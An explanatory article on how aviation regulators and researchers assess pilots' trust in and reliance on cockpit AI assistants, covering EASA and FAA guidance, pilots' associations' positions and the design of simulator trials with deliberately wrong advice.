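# Testing Whether Pilots Trust and Work Well with Cockpit AI Systems

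## Trust, reliance and AI systems in the cockpit

A cockpit AI assistant is an artificial-intelligence system that informs pilots, advises them or carries out tasks for them during flight. Developers and regulators need to know how pilots use such a system as well as how it performs alone, because a crew may ignore good advice or act on bad advice. Researchers usually study this by giving pilots an operational problem in a flight simulator and recording what they do. This work is part of human factors, the study of how people and equipment perform together, and takes most of its vocabulary from earlier research on autopilots, alarms and industrial control systems.

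Suppose an airliner is east of Munich, bound for Vienna, when a passenger collapses with what looks like a heart attack. An AI assistant compares the airports within reach and recommends Salzburg, the nearest. The first officer would rather turn back to Munich, which is a few minutes farther away but has no mountains beside it. Neither pilot knows that the assistant's weather report for Salzburg is forty minutes old, or that a thunderstorm has since moved over the airport.

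Trustworthiness is how far the assistant deserves trust, given its actual performance and limits. The same assistant may deserve a good deal of trust when its weather data are fresh and very little when they are stale. Trust is the captain's attitude, the expectation that the assistant will help achieve the crew's goals under uncertainty and risk. Reliance is what the crew does, in this case turning towards Salzburg. Calibration is the match between the pilots' trust or reliance and what the assistant can do in the situation at hand.

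How much pilots trust a system does not always match how much they rely on it. A captain who doubts the assistant may follow it anyway because there is no time to compare airports by hand. A captain who thinks highly of it may still call Salzburg for the current weather because the airline's procedures require the call. Official definitions tend to blur the distinction between trust and reliance. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02), EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines reliance as the state of a user who chooses "to depend on or to trust in" the system, and over-reliance as an excess of the same. EASA took both definitions from general dictionaries. They use one word for both an attitude and a behaviour, and they give no benchmark for "excess". It is more useful to define the terms by the quality of the advice, so that over-reliance means following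 the system when it is wrong and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right.

High trust can therefore be a fault. A captain who trusts the assistant completely has no reason to ask Salzburg about the weather, and the better the assistant has done on earlier flights, the less reason there is to check. If a developer reports that pilots trust a new assistant more than the old one, that is neither a success nor a failure without evidence of how often each assistant was right.

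Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, repeat a stricter definition from the research literature, on which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that definition, a captain who trusts a good assistant because it has a pleasant voice does not have calibrated trust. They also think that researchers apply the idea of calibration too widely, because it depends on somebody being able to tell whether the advice was correct. They accept that this is possible for "small-world" problems, where one can list the options and outcomes, but doubt it for "large-world" problems, where the goals and the facts are partly unknowable. In their example, a hiker takes the path that a decision aid correctly identifies as shorter, finds no shelter on it when a storm breaks, and gets hurt.

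A diversion raises some questions that have a right answer, such as whether the aircraft can stop on the runway, and others that may not, such as whether saving a patient a few minutes justifies a harder approach. Two good captains could disagree about the second. I think the objection would succeed only if every diversion depended entirely on questions of that kind.

A test can avoid the difficulty by using a case in which one option is clearly wrong. With a thunderstorm over the airfield, for example, Salzburg is the wrong choice for nearly any captain, so comparing trust with correctness makes sense again.

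### How trust guides reliance

Much of the later work builds on Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). Lee and See argue that operators of complex machines have to act without fully understanding them, especially in situations that nobody planned for. People respond to technology socially, in their account, and trust guides their reliance on it when complete understanding is impractical. Workload (the demand that tasks place on a pilot relative to the pilot's capacity) and time pressure also affect reliance, and can lead a crew to rely on an assistant that it does not much trust.

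On this account, operators base their trust on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does, including its record. Process is how it works and whether that suits the task. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether it is being used as they intended. A captain may know that the assistant's last twenty recommendations were sound and that its designers meant it for medical diversions, yet have almost no idea how it ranks the options. With a learned system, operators usually have the least information about process, so their trust depends heavily on the record, and a record gathered in fair weather is a poor guide to how the system will perform in a thunderstorm.

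Lee and See also separate calibration from two other properties of trust. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust differs between levels of capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular component or moment, so that a captain might trust the assistant's runway data and doubt its weather data. Suppose the assistant is right nine times in ten where weather reports are frequent and six times in ten where they are sparse, and a pilot flies equally often in both regions. If the pilot expects it to be right three times in four everywhere, that expectation matches the average exactly but is too low in the first region and too high in the second. An average taken over a whole trial can hide both errors.

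They treat reliance as switching automation on or off, but admit that this is a simplification because reliance is often a matter of degree. The Salzburg crew could turn towards the airport at once, turn while checking the weather, or keep the recommendation as a second choice. Recording only "accepted" or "rejected" would lose the difference between the first two, which is the one that matters for safety.

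### Use, misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), had already sorted the ways in which people deal with automation. Use is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by its operators. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation, for instance when false alarms have taught a crew to ignore a warning. (They had a further category, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a function without regard to what it does to the people left in charge.)

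Lee and See use "misuse" for cases where people inadvertently violate the assumptions on which automation depends. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automatic navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefit of them. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that human operators often do both. A change that reduces one can increase the other. For example, a more insistent assistant may persuade a captain to accept good advice he would otherwise ignore, but it may also persuade him to follow bad advice.

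Parasuraman and Riley caution that it is hard to predict whether a given operator will use automation. Trust, workload and risk can all influence that choice, but these factors interact, and individuals differ widely. Observing a few pilots may therefore be a poor guide to how thousands will behave.

Complacency, one of several narrower terms for problems caused by relying too much on automation, means checking a system less than its actual reliability warrants. Pilots have other things to look at, so checking a very reliable system only now and then may be a sensible use of attention. A pilot who does this will sometimes miss a failure, so one missed failure in a simulator does not establish complacency.

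Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, the term covers users who defer to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. The Salzburg crew could fit this description in two ways. They may never look at the weather radar, or they may see the storm on it and decide that the assistant must have taken it into account. Giving them a reason to look would address only the first problem, because a crew that has already seen the storm needs a reason to believe the radar.

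The resulting errors come in two forms, and a single bad diversion can involve both. In an omission error, pilots miss a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, the assistant gives no warning about the storm, and nobody checks. In a commission error, pilots follow wrong automated advice, as when the crew flies to Salzburg because the assistant listed it first.

### How an AI assistant differs from an autopilot

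Cockpit AI assistants can supply information, give advice or take action. A camera system that finds the runway and displays the aircraft's position relative to it supplies information. The diversion assistant gives advice. A system that steers the aircraft from the gate to the runway takes action. Conventional equipment also does all three, but for the supervising pilot, AI assistants differ in where their behaviour comes from.

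A conventional autopilot follows rules written by engineers. It can surprise pilots, often because it is in a different mode from the one they think it is in, but pilots can learn beforehand what each mode does, and engineers can trace a surprise back to a requirement. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, points out that such behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through the usual chain of requirements and may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality or the model itself. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that developers have frozen before approval, so an assistant covered by it does not learn during the flight. A later update can still change how the assistant behaves, and then part of a pilot's experience with the old version no longer applies.

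A learned system's competence is also uneven, in ways a pilot may be unable to see. Developers declare an operational design domain, the range of conditions for which they designed the learned component. EASA uses the term "novelty" for an input that satisfies every declared limit but differs in some respect that nobody thought to list. A novelty may look ordinary to the pilot. A human colleague who handles hard cases well can usually handle easy ones, and pilots may expect the same of a learned system, but a system that handles hard cases may still fail on easy ones.

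Supervising a learned assistant is therefore different from supervising an autopilot. With an autopilot, the pilot compares what the aircraft is doing with what the selected mode should make it do. With a learned assistant, the pilot often has no such expectation and has to judge the output on the evidence. Some designs make this easy. The camera-based landing system in EASA's guidance, a prototype by the company Daedalean, shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners it has detected, so the pilot can quickly see whether they are in the right place. It also disables its guidance when its estimated uncertainty is high. Diversion advice takes longer to check. To verify that Salzburg is the best choice, the crew would have to redo much of the comparison that the assistant was supposed to save them.

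### EASA's levels of AI

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA sorts AI systems into six levels by how much of the deciding and acting they do and how much authority the human user keeps. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps the user to gather and analyse information | Full | Daedalean's camera-based landing guidance |
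| 1B, assistance | Helps the user to choose between options | Full | Radio-frequency suggestions that the pilot checks before tuning |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically, with decisions under the user's direction | Full | Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial | Proxima, an imaginary co-pilot for single-pilot airliners |
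| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the user can override when safety requires it | Limited, upon alerting | None; EASA's example is an operator supervising a fleet of drones |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable | None |

The diversion assistant belongs at 1B, and it would stay there even if it displayed only some of the available airports, since EASA counts a partial list of options as support for a decision. The captain keeps full formal authority, but the crew may never discuss an airport that the list omits, so the level is a poor guide to how much the assistant influences the choice. Low levels also carry a risk of complacency and over-reliance, which EASA notes even for the radio-frequency tool, whose suggestions a pilot can check by listening to the controller.

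The boundaries between levels are not entirely firm. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. Boeing's taxi system reads the controller's clearance back by radio without a pilot's separate approval, a kind of authority typical of 2B, yet a worked example in the same guidance classifies the system as 2A because it resembles 2A in most other respects. Even with "full authority", a crew can stop a wrong readback only if it notices the error while the system is transmitting.

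EASA describes Level 2B as teamwork. The human and the AI system pursue a shared goal, reallocate tasks as events unfold, and share situation awareness. For a pilot, situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. EASA says an AI system has only a "situation representation", not awareness, but keeps the term "situation awareness" for ease of reading. EASA invented the Proxima example because in 2024 it knew of no compelling Level 2 case outside research.

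EASA has since expanded the scheme. Its 2026 conference paper lists a Level 0 for systems that process information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. In June, EASA (2026) announced a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. Levels 1 and 2 are still the relevant levels for assistants that work with pilots on board.

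### Psychological compatibility

Some people ask whether a cockpit AI assistant is "psychologically compatible" with its crew, but this is not an established certification measure. EASA's human-factors guidance instead covers explainability, human-AI teaming, the style of interaction, and the management of errors and failures. The phrase applies more naturally to human crews, where it suggests colleagues who can work in a small space and make hard decisions together without getting in each other's way.

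An assistant can reasonably be said to work well with pilots if its timing, communication and share of authority fit how they think and work together. All three can be observed. A recommendation that arrives while the captain is talking to the controller is badly timed, even if it is sound. If the assistant says only "Salzburg", the first officer has no reasoning to question. If it says "Salzburg, nearest, weather forty minutes old", the crew can see why it chose Salzburg and that they need to ask whether the weather has changed. If the assistant enters the new route into the flight computer before the pilots have agreed on it, a first officer who prefers Munich has to undo the change as well as object to it.

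An assistant can fit a crew well in this sense without being safe. One that seldom interrupts, uses the crew's shorthand and leaves little to do may be pleasant to fly with, but it may also be the one that pilots check least. A useful test of compatibility is how well the two pilots work together when the assistant recommends the wrong airport.

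## What certification asks of tests with pilots

The rule that comes closest to requiring such a test predates cockpit AI. EASA adopted it in 2007 as CS 25.1302, part of its certification specifications for large aeroplanes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted its own version in 2013 as section 25.1302 of the American regulations. Both versions cover installed equipment that pilots use from their seats, and both are based on the premise that competent, well-trained crews make mistakes. A manufacturer must therefore design the flight deck to contribute little to crew error and to let the crew manage the errors that still occur.

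### The rule applied to a diversion assistant

The first of the rule's four parts requires that the crew have the controls and information it needs for its tasks. For a diversion, that information plausibly includes the age of the weather report.

Second, controls and information must be clear and suit the urgency of the task. A crew with a dying passenger has no time to read three pages of reasoning about Salzburg. Where safety depends on it, controls and information must also show pilots what their actions have done to the aircraft or its systems, such as whether touching the airport's name has already changed the route.

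Third, the equipment's behavior must be predictable and unambiguous wherever it matters to the operation, and the crew must be able to intervene. This is the hardest requirement to apply to a learned system. A workable reading of "predictable" is that pilots should know when the assistant will recommend an airport, which data it uses and what it does when those data are missing. Requiring them to foresee which airport it will choose would be less workable, because pilots who could do that would not need the assistant.

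Fourth, the equipment must, as far as practicable, help the crew manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. This requirement doesn't cover slips in manual flying, and it assumes that the crew is acting in good faith. Under official guidance, manufacturers can comply by helping pilots detect an error or recover from it, making its effects obvious while a safe landing is still possible, discouraging it with guards and confirmation steps, or designing the system so that the error does no harm. Turning towards Salzburg because of an outdated weather report would be such an error. Showing the age of the report beside the airport's name would help the crew detect it, and keeping Munich on the display, with the fuel needed to get there, would help them recover.

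EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2022) proposes revisions to both the rule and the guidance on complying with it. The draft rule takes up about a page and the draft guidance more than forty. The European guidance is AMC 25.1302 (AMC stands for "acceptable means of compliance"), and the American equivalent is Advisory Circular 25.1302-1. A manufacturer may comply in another way if the authority agrees.

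The certification requirements for "installed" equipment do not cover a diversion assistant on a pilot's tablet, which would normally come under the rules for operators instead. An assistant that gives the same advice could therefore face quite different scrutiny depending on whether it is installed in the aircraft or runs on a tablet.

### Evaluations and tests

Manufacturers can offer several kinds of evidence under the rule, and only some of them involve pilots.

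| Means of compliance | What the manufacturer supplies | What it could show about the diversion assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A comparison with a system already approved | The display works like one that pilots know |
| Design description | Drawings and an account of how the system works | The age of the weather report appears beside every airport |
| Calculation or analysis | A computed or reasoned result | Pilots have time to read the options before they must turn |
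| Evaluation | Results from a mock-up, simulator or aircraft that need not match the final design | Crews notice a stale weather report on a prototype display |
| Test | Results from the conforming system on a bench, in a simulator or in flight | Crews can manage errors when using the system that will enter service |

A simulator session is a test only if the system conforms, meaning it matches the design the manufacturer wants approved. Otherwise it is an evaluation. The authority generally does not attend evaluations, and manufacturers hold many of them early, while the design is still easy to change.

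For a learned system, the distinction matters even if the display never changes. Suppose an early version of the assistant makes mostly absurd mistakes, such as recommending an airport that has closed for the night, and crews catch nearly all of them in the evaluation. The developer then retrains the model, which now makes fewer but more plausible mistakes. The evaluation would overstate how well crews can catch the mistakes of the version they fly with.

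Developers can avoid part of this problem by scripting the wrong advice. A mock-up that recommends Salzburg on cue is enough to show how pilots respond to that mistake. It doesn't show how often the real model would make the mistake, and testing the real model with a few dozen crews would show very little about that.

The manufacturer presents evidence of compliance, and the authority decides whether to accept it. In the United States, the FAA can delegate some of these findings to authorised employees of the manufacturer, a practice that drew heavy criticism after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. EASA relies on declarations from design organisations it has approved, and decides how closely to examine each part of a project according to the risk. Novelty and complexity are both reasons for closer examination, so EASA is likely to examine an early AI assistant closely.

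### No pass mark for trust

Neither version of the rule mentions trust or sets a minimum share of crews that must catch an error. Part of the reason is that, according to the guidance, there is no validated method for predicting how probable crew errors are. The certification finding therefore depends on expert judgement about whether trained pilots can do their tasks safely with the equipment.

A pass mark for trust would be hard to defend. A minimum score on a trust questionnaire would favour assistants that pilots believe too readily, and a maximum would penalise assistants that deserve pilots' trust. A threshold for behaviour makes more sense, such as an authority requiring that nine in ten crews reject Salzburg. But the manufacturer could meet that threshold by making the thunderstorm easier to see, so the threshold would mean little without an agreed scenario.

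The manufacturer and the authority agree on the test scenario for each project. This lets them fit the scenario to the equipment, but it makes assistants hard to compare, because results from an easy scenario and a hard one can support the same finding.

### What EASA's 2024 guidance adds for AI

EASA's concept paper on machine learning supplements the general rule for Level 1 systems, which assist the pilot, and Level 2 systems, which team up with the pilot. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not yet as definitive or detailed guidance. EASA can still refer to it in a certification review item, a document for handling a specific issue during certification. Applicants can also use the paper to learn early what EASA is likely to expect.

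Under the objectives on explanations, the developer works out whether the pilot needs an explanation for each output that matters to a task. Any explanation should be valid and clear, arrive when the pilot has time to use it, and help the pilot judge whether the advice is appropriate. Pilots should also be able to ask for more detail. "Nearest airport, weather forty minutes old" would go some way towards meeting these objectives. A confident paragraph about runway length and hospital access might not, because it could make Salzburg sound better without helping the pilot find out about the storm.

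EASA also wants developers to choose how detailed or abstract an explanation is based on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and how much users generally trust the system. Trust is treated here as a condition that designers must account for, with no target level. One risk is that a developer could give short explanations to crews that already trust the assistant, even though those crews may most need a reason to check it.

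For Level 2, EASA introduced the idea of human-AI teaming. The system should be able to share awareness with the pilot, reallocate tasks, argue for an alternative and deal with the pilot's refusal. It could save a captain from a bad choice, but it could also argue well for one, so a trial at this level has to include disagreements in which the pilot is right.

The objectives on error management extend the fourth part of the older rule. Developers should make user errors less likely and make the system tolerate any that occur. In some cases, the system should also detect a user's error and help to correct it. But the assistant checks the pilot's decisions against the same information that may have made its own advice wrong. If its weather report is forty minutes old, it could treat the first officer's preference for Munich as the error.

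EASA deals with over-reliance more directly in an annex, where it adapts a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI to aviation. Developers using the original checklist answer whether users could come to over-rely on the system and whether there are procedures to prevent it. A developer can answer such questions by pointing to a training course, but testing whether the training works requires seeing how pilots respond when the system sometimes gives them wrong advice.

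The strongest basis for demanding that kind of evidence is in the paper EASA prepared for the September 2026 conference in Kuala Lumpur. It warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations and whether the validation evidence covers edge cases. If a manufacturer's safety case assumes that crews will check the weather before accepting Salzburg, these questions give the authority a reason to ask for proof that they do.

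EASA also wants assurance effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. It suggests that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Applied to the cockpit, that reasoning would give manufacturers an incentive to assume that pilots are diligent, since an assistant whose advice the crew always checks seems to need less assurance. A trial can show whether crews do always check the advice.

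### The proposed European rules

The concept paper prepares for formal rules that EASA is drafting under rulemaking task RMT.0742. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Those requirements apply to cockpit equipment only through aviation law, so EASA has to write its own version.

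One of them concerns over-reliance. Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness is a modest standard, because a captain can pass a course on automation bias and still turn towards Salzburg without calling for the weather. Evidence that pilots catch wrong advice is therefore stronger than evidence that they know about the problem.

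AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes EASA's proposal as a general standard for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the human-factors part is meant to ensure that operators understand the system's limitations and can intervene safely when necessary. The proposal classifies systems by their authority and sets requirements according to their effect on safety. It initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and bars safety-related systems from learning while in operation.

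EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations once a system is in service. In that account, the indicators concern how the system performs, and EASA gives no figure for acceptable over-reliance by users. A system could meet every performance target while crews gradually stopped checking it. Monitoring would reveal this only if somebody also recorded what the crews did.

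The rules are still some way off. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported on 10 September that EASA's responses were still pending. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the task cover all related certification specifications and their guidance, so EASA could amend CS 25.1302 or its guidance. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates this phase of the work from 2024 to 2027.

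The proposed third issue of the concept paper is at a similar stage. EASA took comments on it until 12 August 2026 and describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. It covers the most automated systems, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward), and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge). Symbolic AI could matter for pilots' trust because engineers can often trace a rule-based recommendation to the rule behind it, although the recommendation could still be wrong if it relied on an old weather report.

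Developers are already working on systems before the final text is ready. The finalists in a competition that EASA held in September included FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. According to AVweb, Kairós intends the system to make its reasoning traceable and leaves the decision to the pilot. The system is similar to the diversion assistant, and this kind of system is likely to need approval first. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. If he is right, testers can focus on how crews use advice in the near term and study shared authority later.

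### The FAA's approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan and creates no new certification requirement. In it, the FAA favours an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes learned AI, which developers freeze before use, from learning AI, which continues to change in operation. The FAA also warns against personifying AI. It prefers to treat an AI system as a tool and keep responsibility with people, which fits poorly with EASA's language of teams and collaboration.

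The difference in language could lead to different trials. A trial of a tool tests whether the crew can use it, notice when it fails and manage without it. A trial of a teammate also tests how tasks and authority pass between the pilot and the system. For a Level 1B diversion assistant, the two trials would be much alike, and section 25.1302 already covers most of what they would test. They would differ more for a system like Proxima, EASA's imaginary co-pilot, which makes its own decisions.

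The FAA and EASA are trying to coordinate. In June, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported that their leaders would meet regularly to track flight deck automation, certification pathways and data sharing. A manufacturer that sells to airlines in both the US and Europe would much prefer one trial that satisfies both authorities.

### The pilots' objection to cultivating trust

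Pilots' associations worry instead that regulators and developers will treat trust as something to produce. In their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) note that some regulators have focused on creating "trust" or "confidence" in AI. They argue that doing this as a branding exercise would make the systems less effective and less safe. They believe trust should result from transparency, thorough certification, understanding and training, and they reject blind faith both as an end in itself and as a precursor to deployment.

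ECA and IFALPA call trust crucial for putting AI to use. They want a continuous effort to build calibrated trust, which they define much as researchers do, and they expect professionals to challenge AI outputs where necessary. A trial in which the assistant recommends the wrong airport fits this position well, as long as nobody counts a high trust score as a success.

The objection is only partly fair as a description of EASA's framework. EASA's central term is trustworthiness, a property of the system, and EASA asks for evidence that the system works and that people can oversee it. But one objective of its proposed rules is to support the deployment of AI, and its conference paper lists public confidence among the matters to consider. An agency with those aims could come to welcome rising trust for its own sake.

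The two sides disagree more sharply about authority. ECA and IFALPA want AI systems to present options, never a fixed outcome, and to show how the options were selected and the confidence level of each. They want the pilot to choose and to start any action. In Halldale, ECA also cautions against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. EASA's Level 2B grants some, since the system decides and acts under supervision. Even the diversion assistant would not meet the pilot groups' demands if it offered only Salzburg. A ranked list would meet them as worded, but a hurried crew may simply take the first option.

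ECA and IFALPA also argue that if pilots share decisions with an AI system, it may be unclear who is responsible, and people may act to shift blame instead of seeking the best outcome. A captain who overrides the assistant and flies back to Munich may have to explain the extra minutes if the passenger dies, while following the assistant to Salzburg would be easier to defend. The captain could therefore follow advice he does not trust. A simulator test would probably miss this, because pilots face no inquiry when a simulated passenger dies.

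The pilots' associations and EASA also disagree about how much of a system people must be able to understand. ECA and IFALPA consider "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for use on board. EASA treats the limits of human comprehension as one of the challenges to address in its guidance. Read strictly, the pilots' demand would exclude many neural networks, possibly including the camera-based landing aid, even though its output is easy to check. The demand is much better justified for the diversion assistant, because its advice is not easy to check.

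Both sides rely on training to give pilots the understanding they need. ECA and IFALPA want it to include critical thinking and decision-making under stress, and want pilots to understand a system fully before it enters operation. Under Section 25.1302, equipment is assessed with pilots trained to use it, so a trial has to reproduce the training that airlines will give. If the manufacturer's crews have had a full day on the assistant's known weaknesses and airline crews will get a twenty-minute video, the trial will overstate how many airline crews will reject Salzburg.

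## How a simulator trial is designed

### The question and the assistant's function

A trial needs a question that testers can answer by observing what crews do. "Do pilots trust the diversion assistant?" is too vague, because a yes could be good or bad. "Do trained crews notice that Salzburg's weather report is out of date before they commit to landing there?" is specific enough for testers to decide which scenario to build, whom to recruit and what to record.

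Early sessions can reasonably address easier questions. Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, connected a large language model to a simulated Airbus A320 and invited three professional pilots to fly two emergencies with its advice. The pilots explained what they found useful and what they missed, such as voice control, which a developer needs to know early. The team noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster. But the team didn't deliberately include wrong advice or run a comparison condition, so the sessions couldn't show whether these pilots would have followed bad advice just as quickly.

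The developer also has to state what the assistant is for. The revised guidance on crew error in EASA's *CS-25 Amdt 28* gives "enhance situational awareness" as an example of a statement that needs more explanation. EASA wants the developer to describe the crew's tasks and decisions, the other information the crew will use, and any assumptions about the crew or the operation. For the diversion assistant, the statement might be that it ranks airports by flying time, runway, weather and medical care, and that the crew confirms the weather before choosing. A trial can check the assumption that pilots will confirm the weather.

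### Choosing the pilots

The most detailed advice on participants is in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry group. It grew out of GAMA's review of the recommendations that followed the 737 MAX accidents. One recommendation was that tests should involve trained pilots who resemble the eventual users. Staff from Boeing, Embraer and other manufacturers wrote the advice, which is voluntary.

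GAMA sorts pilots into three categories. Manufacturers' pilots include test pilots, instructors and the pilots who support customers. Operational pilots fly for airlines and other operators, and authority pilots judge compliance for the regulator. For early evaluations, GAMA usually ranks test pilots first, since they know how to look for design faults and describe them. For certification tests, it ranks operational pilots first and development test pilots last. An airline captain on the fourth flight of the day may miss the time printed beside Salzburg's weather, which a test pilot may spot because looking for such details is part of the job.

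GAMA advises against using a test pilot who helped develop the design, the scenarios or the test plan as a participant. That pilot knows where the assistant gets its weather data and may know that a storm is coming, so catching the assistant's error would prove little. A suitable participant is a "naïve pilot", who has no advance knowledge of the test plan and did not help develop the system. If operational pilots are unavailable, a manufacturer's pilots with airline experience can take part instead, with the authority's approval. They may operate the controls much as airline pilots do, but they may also have a higher opinion of their employer's new product, which is a serious drawback in a trial about trust.

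Experience affects the errors pilots make and how they interpret flight deck information. GAMA therefore recommends including some pilots with roughly the minimum hours for the aircraft and some with more than 3,000, and a mix of captains and first officers. Both pilots in a crew should come from the same operator, so that differences in procedure aren't mistaken for design problems. Where feasible, the sample should also cover two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds.

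Researchers find this hard to achieve. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang and colleagues had 32 professional pilots, a large sample for this field, use a diversion adviser much like the one in the Salzburg example. Only two of the pilots were captains. First officers know how to choose an airport, but they have less practice than captains at making the final decision.

GAMA sets a target of three to five flight crews, including any crew from the authority, and cites AMC 25.1302 Amendment 28. But in that document, EASA gives the usually accepted number as three to five flight crew *members*. GAMA's figure matches a 2022 agreement by CATA, a group of the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian certification authorities. CATA treats three to five different crews as a minimum and recommends as many as practicable. On a two-pilot aircraft, five crews are ten pilots, while five crew members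 make only two full crews. Counting crews suits the diversion assistant better, because the two pilots catch or miss the storm together. Even five crews can reveal only fairly common problems.

If the question concerns the captain alone, a trial can use fewer pilots by having one confederate, a pilot who knows the script, fly as first officer with three to five different captains. GAMA wants the authority to approve this arrangement. The confederate can make sure that every captain faces the same situation, for example by never mentioning Munich. However, the trial then no longer measures teamwork. In service, a first officer who disliked the mountains might have spoken up and prevented the error.

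### Training without giving the failure away

Participants need enough training that testers can rule out ignorance as the cause of a mistake. GAMA says the training should cover the equipment, the method of assessment and any rating scales, but warns that dwelling on one failure alert could lead crews to expect that failure. EASA adds that nobody should tell the crew about the planned failures or ask its opinion of the scenarios beforehand. Testers should tell the crew that the trial assesses the flight deck, not the pilots.

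Giving pilots the same training that airlines will provide can alert them to the problems planned for the trial. If an instructor shows the crew an outdated weather report in the morning and they encounter one in the afternoon, the trial mainly measures memory. Testers can make the event less predictable by covering all the assistant's known limits with equal emphasis and leaving some days between training and test, although requiring a second visit makes airline pilots harder to recruit.

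Zhang and colleagues told their pilots, accurately, that the AI considered only what its table displayed. This gave the pilots a clue to the last scenario, in which the recommendation was poor because the AI ignored air traffic.

A questionnaire given before a simulator flight can alert pilots to the failure being tested. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), student pilots answered questions about their trust in GPS before flying scenarios with false GPS signals. Asking first captures their attitude before the failure changes it, but it may also make them watch the GPS more closely. Testers could mix the GPS questions with others about the radio, the autopilot and the displays, or collect the answers weeks earlier.

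### Scenarios in which the assistant is right, wrong, silent or late

The Vienna flight can serve for several tests if the designer changes the weather and the assistant's behaviour.

| Assistant's behaviour | What happens on the flight | What testers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Salzburg is clear and the storm is over Munich | The crew accepts Salzburg after a reasonable check |
| Wrong, detectable | The storm is over Salzburg; the display gives the report's age and the weather radar shows the storm | The crew notices one of these cues and rejects Salzburg |
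| Wrong, hard to detect | The storm is over Salzburg; the display gives a false, recent time for the report, and only the controller has the current weather | The crew asks the controller |
| Silent | The storm reaches Salzburg after the crew has turned towards it, and the assistant gives no warning | The crew keeps checking the weather |
| Late | The assistant recommends a suitable airport two minutes after the crew had to choose | The crew decides without it and does not change course needlessly |

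In the first scenario, the storm has to be over Munich. If both airports were suitable, a crew could reject good advice and fly to Munich without making a mistake, so testers could not count that choice as under-reliance.

Even when an error is hard to detect, the crew must have some way to detect it. If they could not learn of the storm from the radar, the controller or the display, the trial would show what happens after an undetectable failure, but not whether the crew relied on the assistant too much. Zhang and colleagues handled this well. In their last scenario, a power cut closes Hamburg's airport and the adviser recommends Hanover, the usual alternative. But many other aircraft bound for Hamburg will want to go there too. Pilots in a focus group had raised this traffic problem without prompting, so the researchers knew that a pilot could reasonably think of it.

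The assistant's silence needs the most explanation in training, because it could mean that the assistant has found no problem, has no data or has stopped working. The designer has to decide which of these applies and whether the crew could tell. For late advice, the delay has to match how long crews take, which the designer can measure in a rehearsal.

To decide which errors to plant, developers can start with failures the model has already produced. GAMA (2024) also offers a method for predicting crews' errors of omission and commission. Planting only spectacular failures, which pilots are likely to catch, would make the assistant look safer than it is.

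EASA expects a dry run before the trial to check that the scenarios make operational sense. Designers can be wrong about this. Zhang and colleagues thought the obvious choice for pilots with a heart-attack patient between Tenerife and mainland Europe was Casablanca, the closest airport, but the focus group preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. The researchers kept Casablanca as the adviser's recommendation to see how pilots would respond to an option they disliked.

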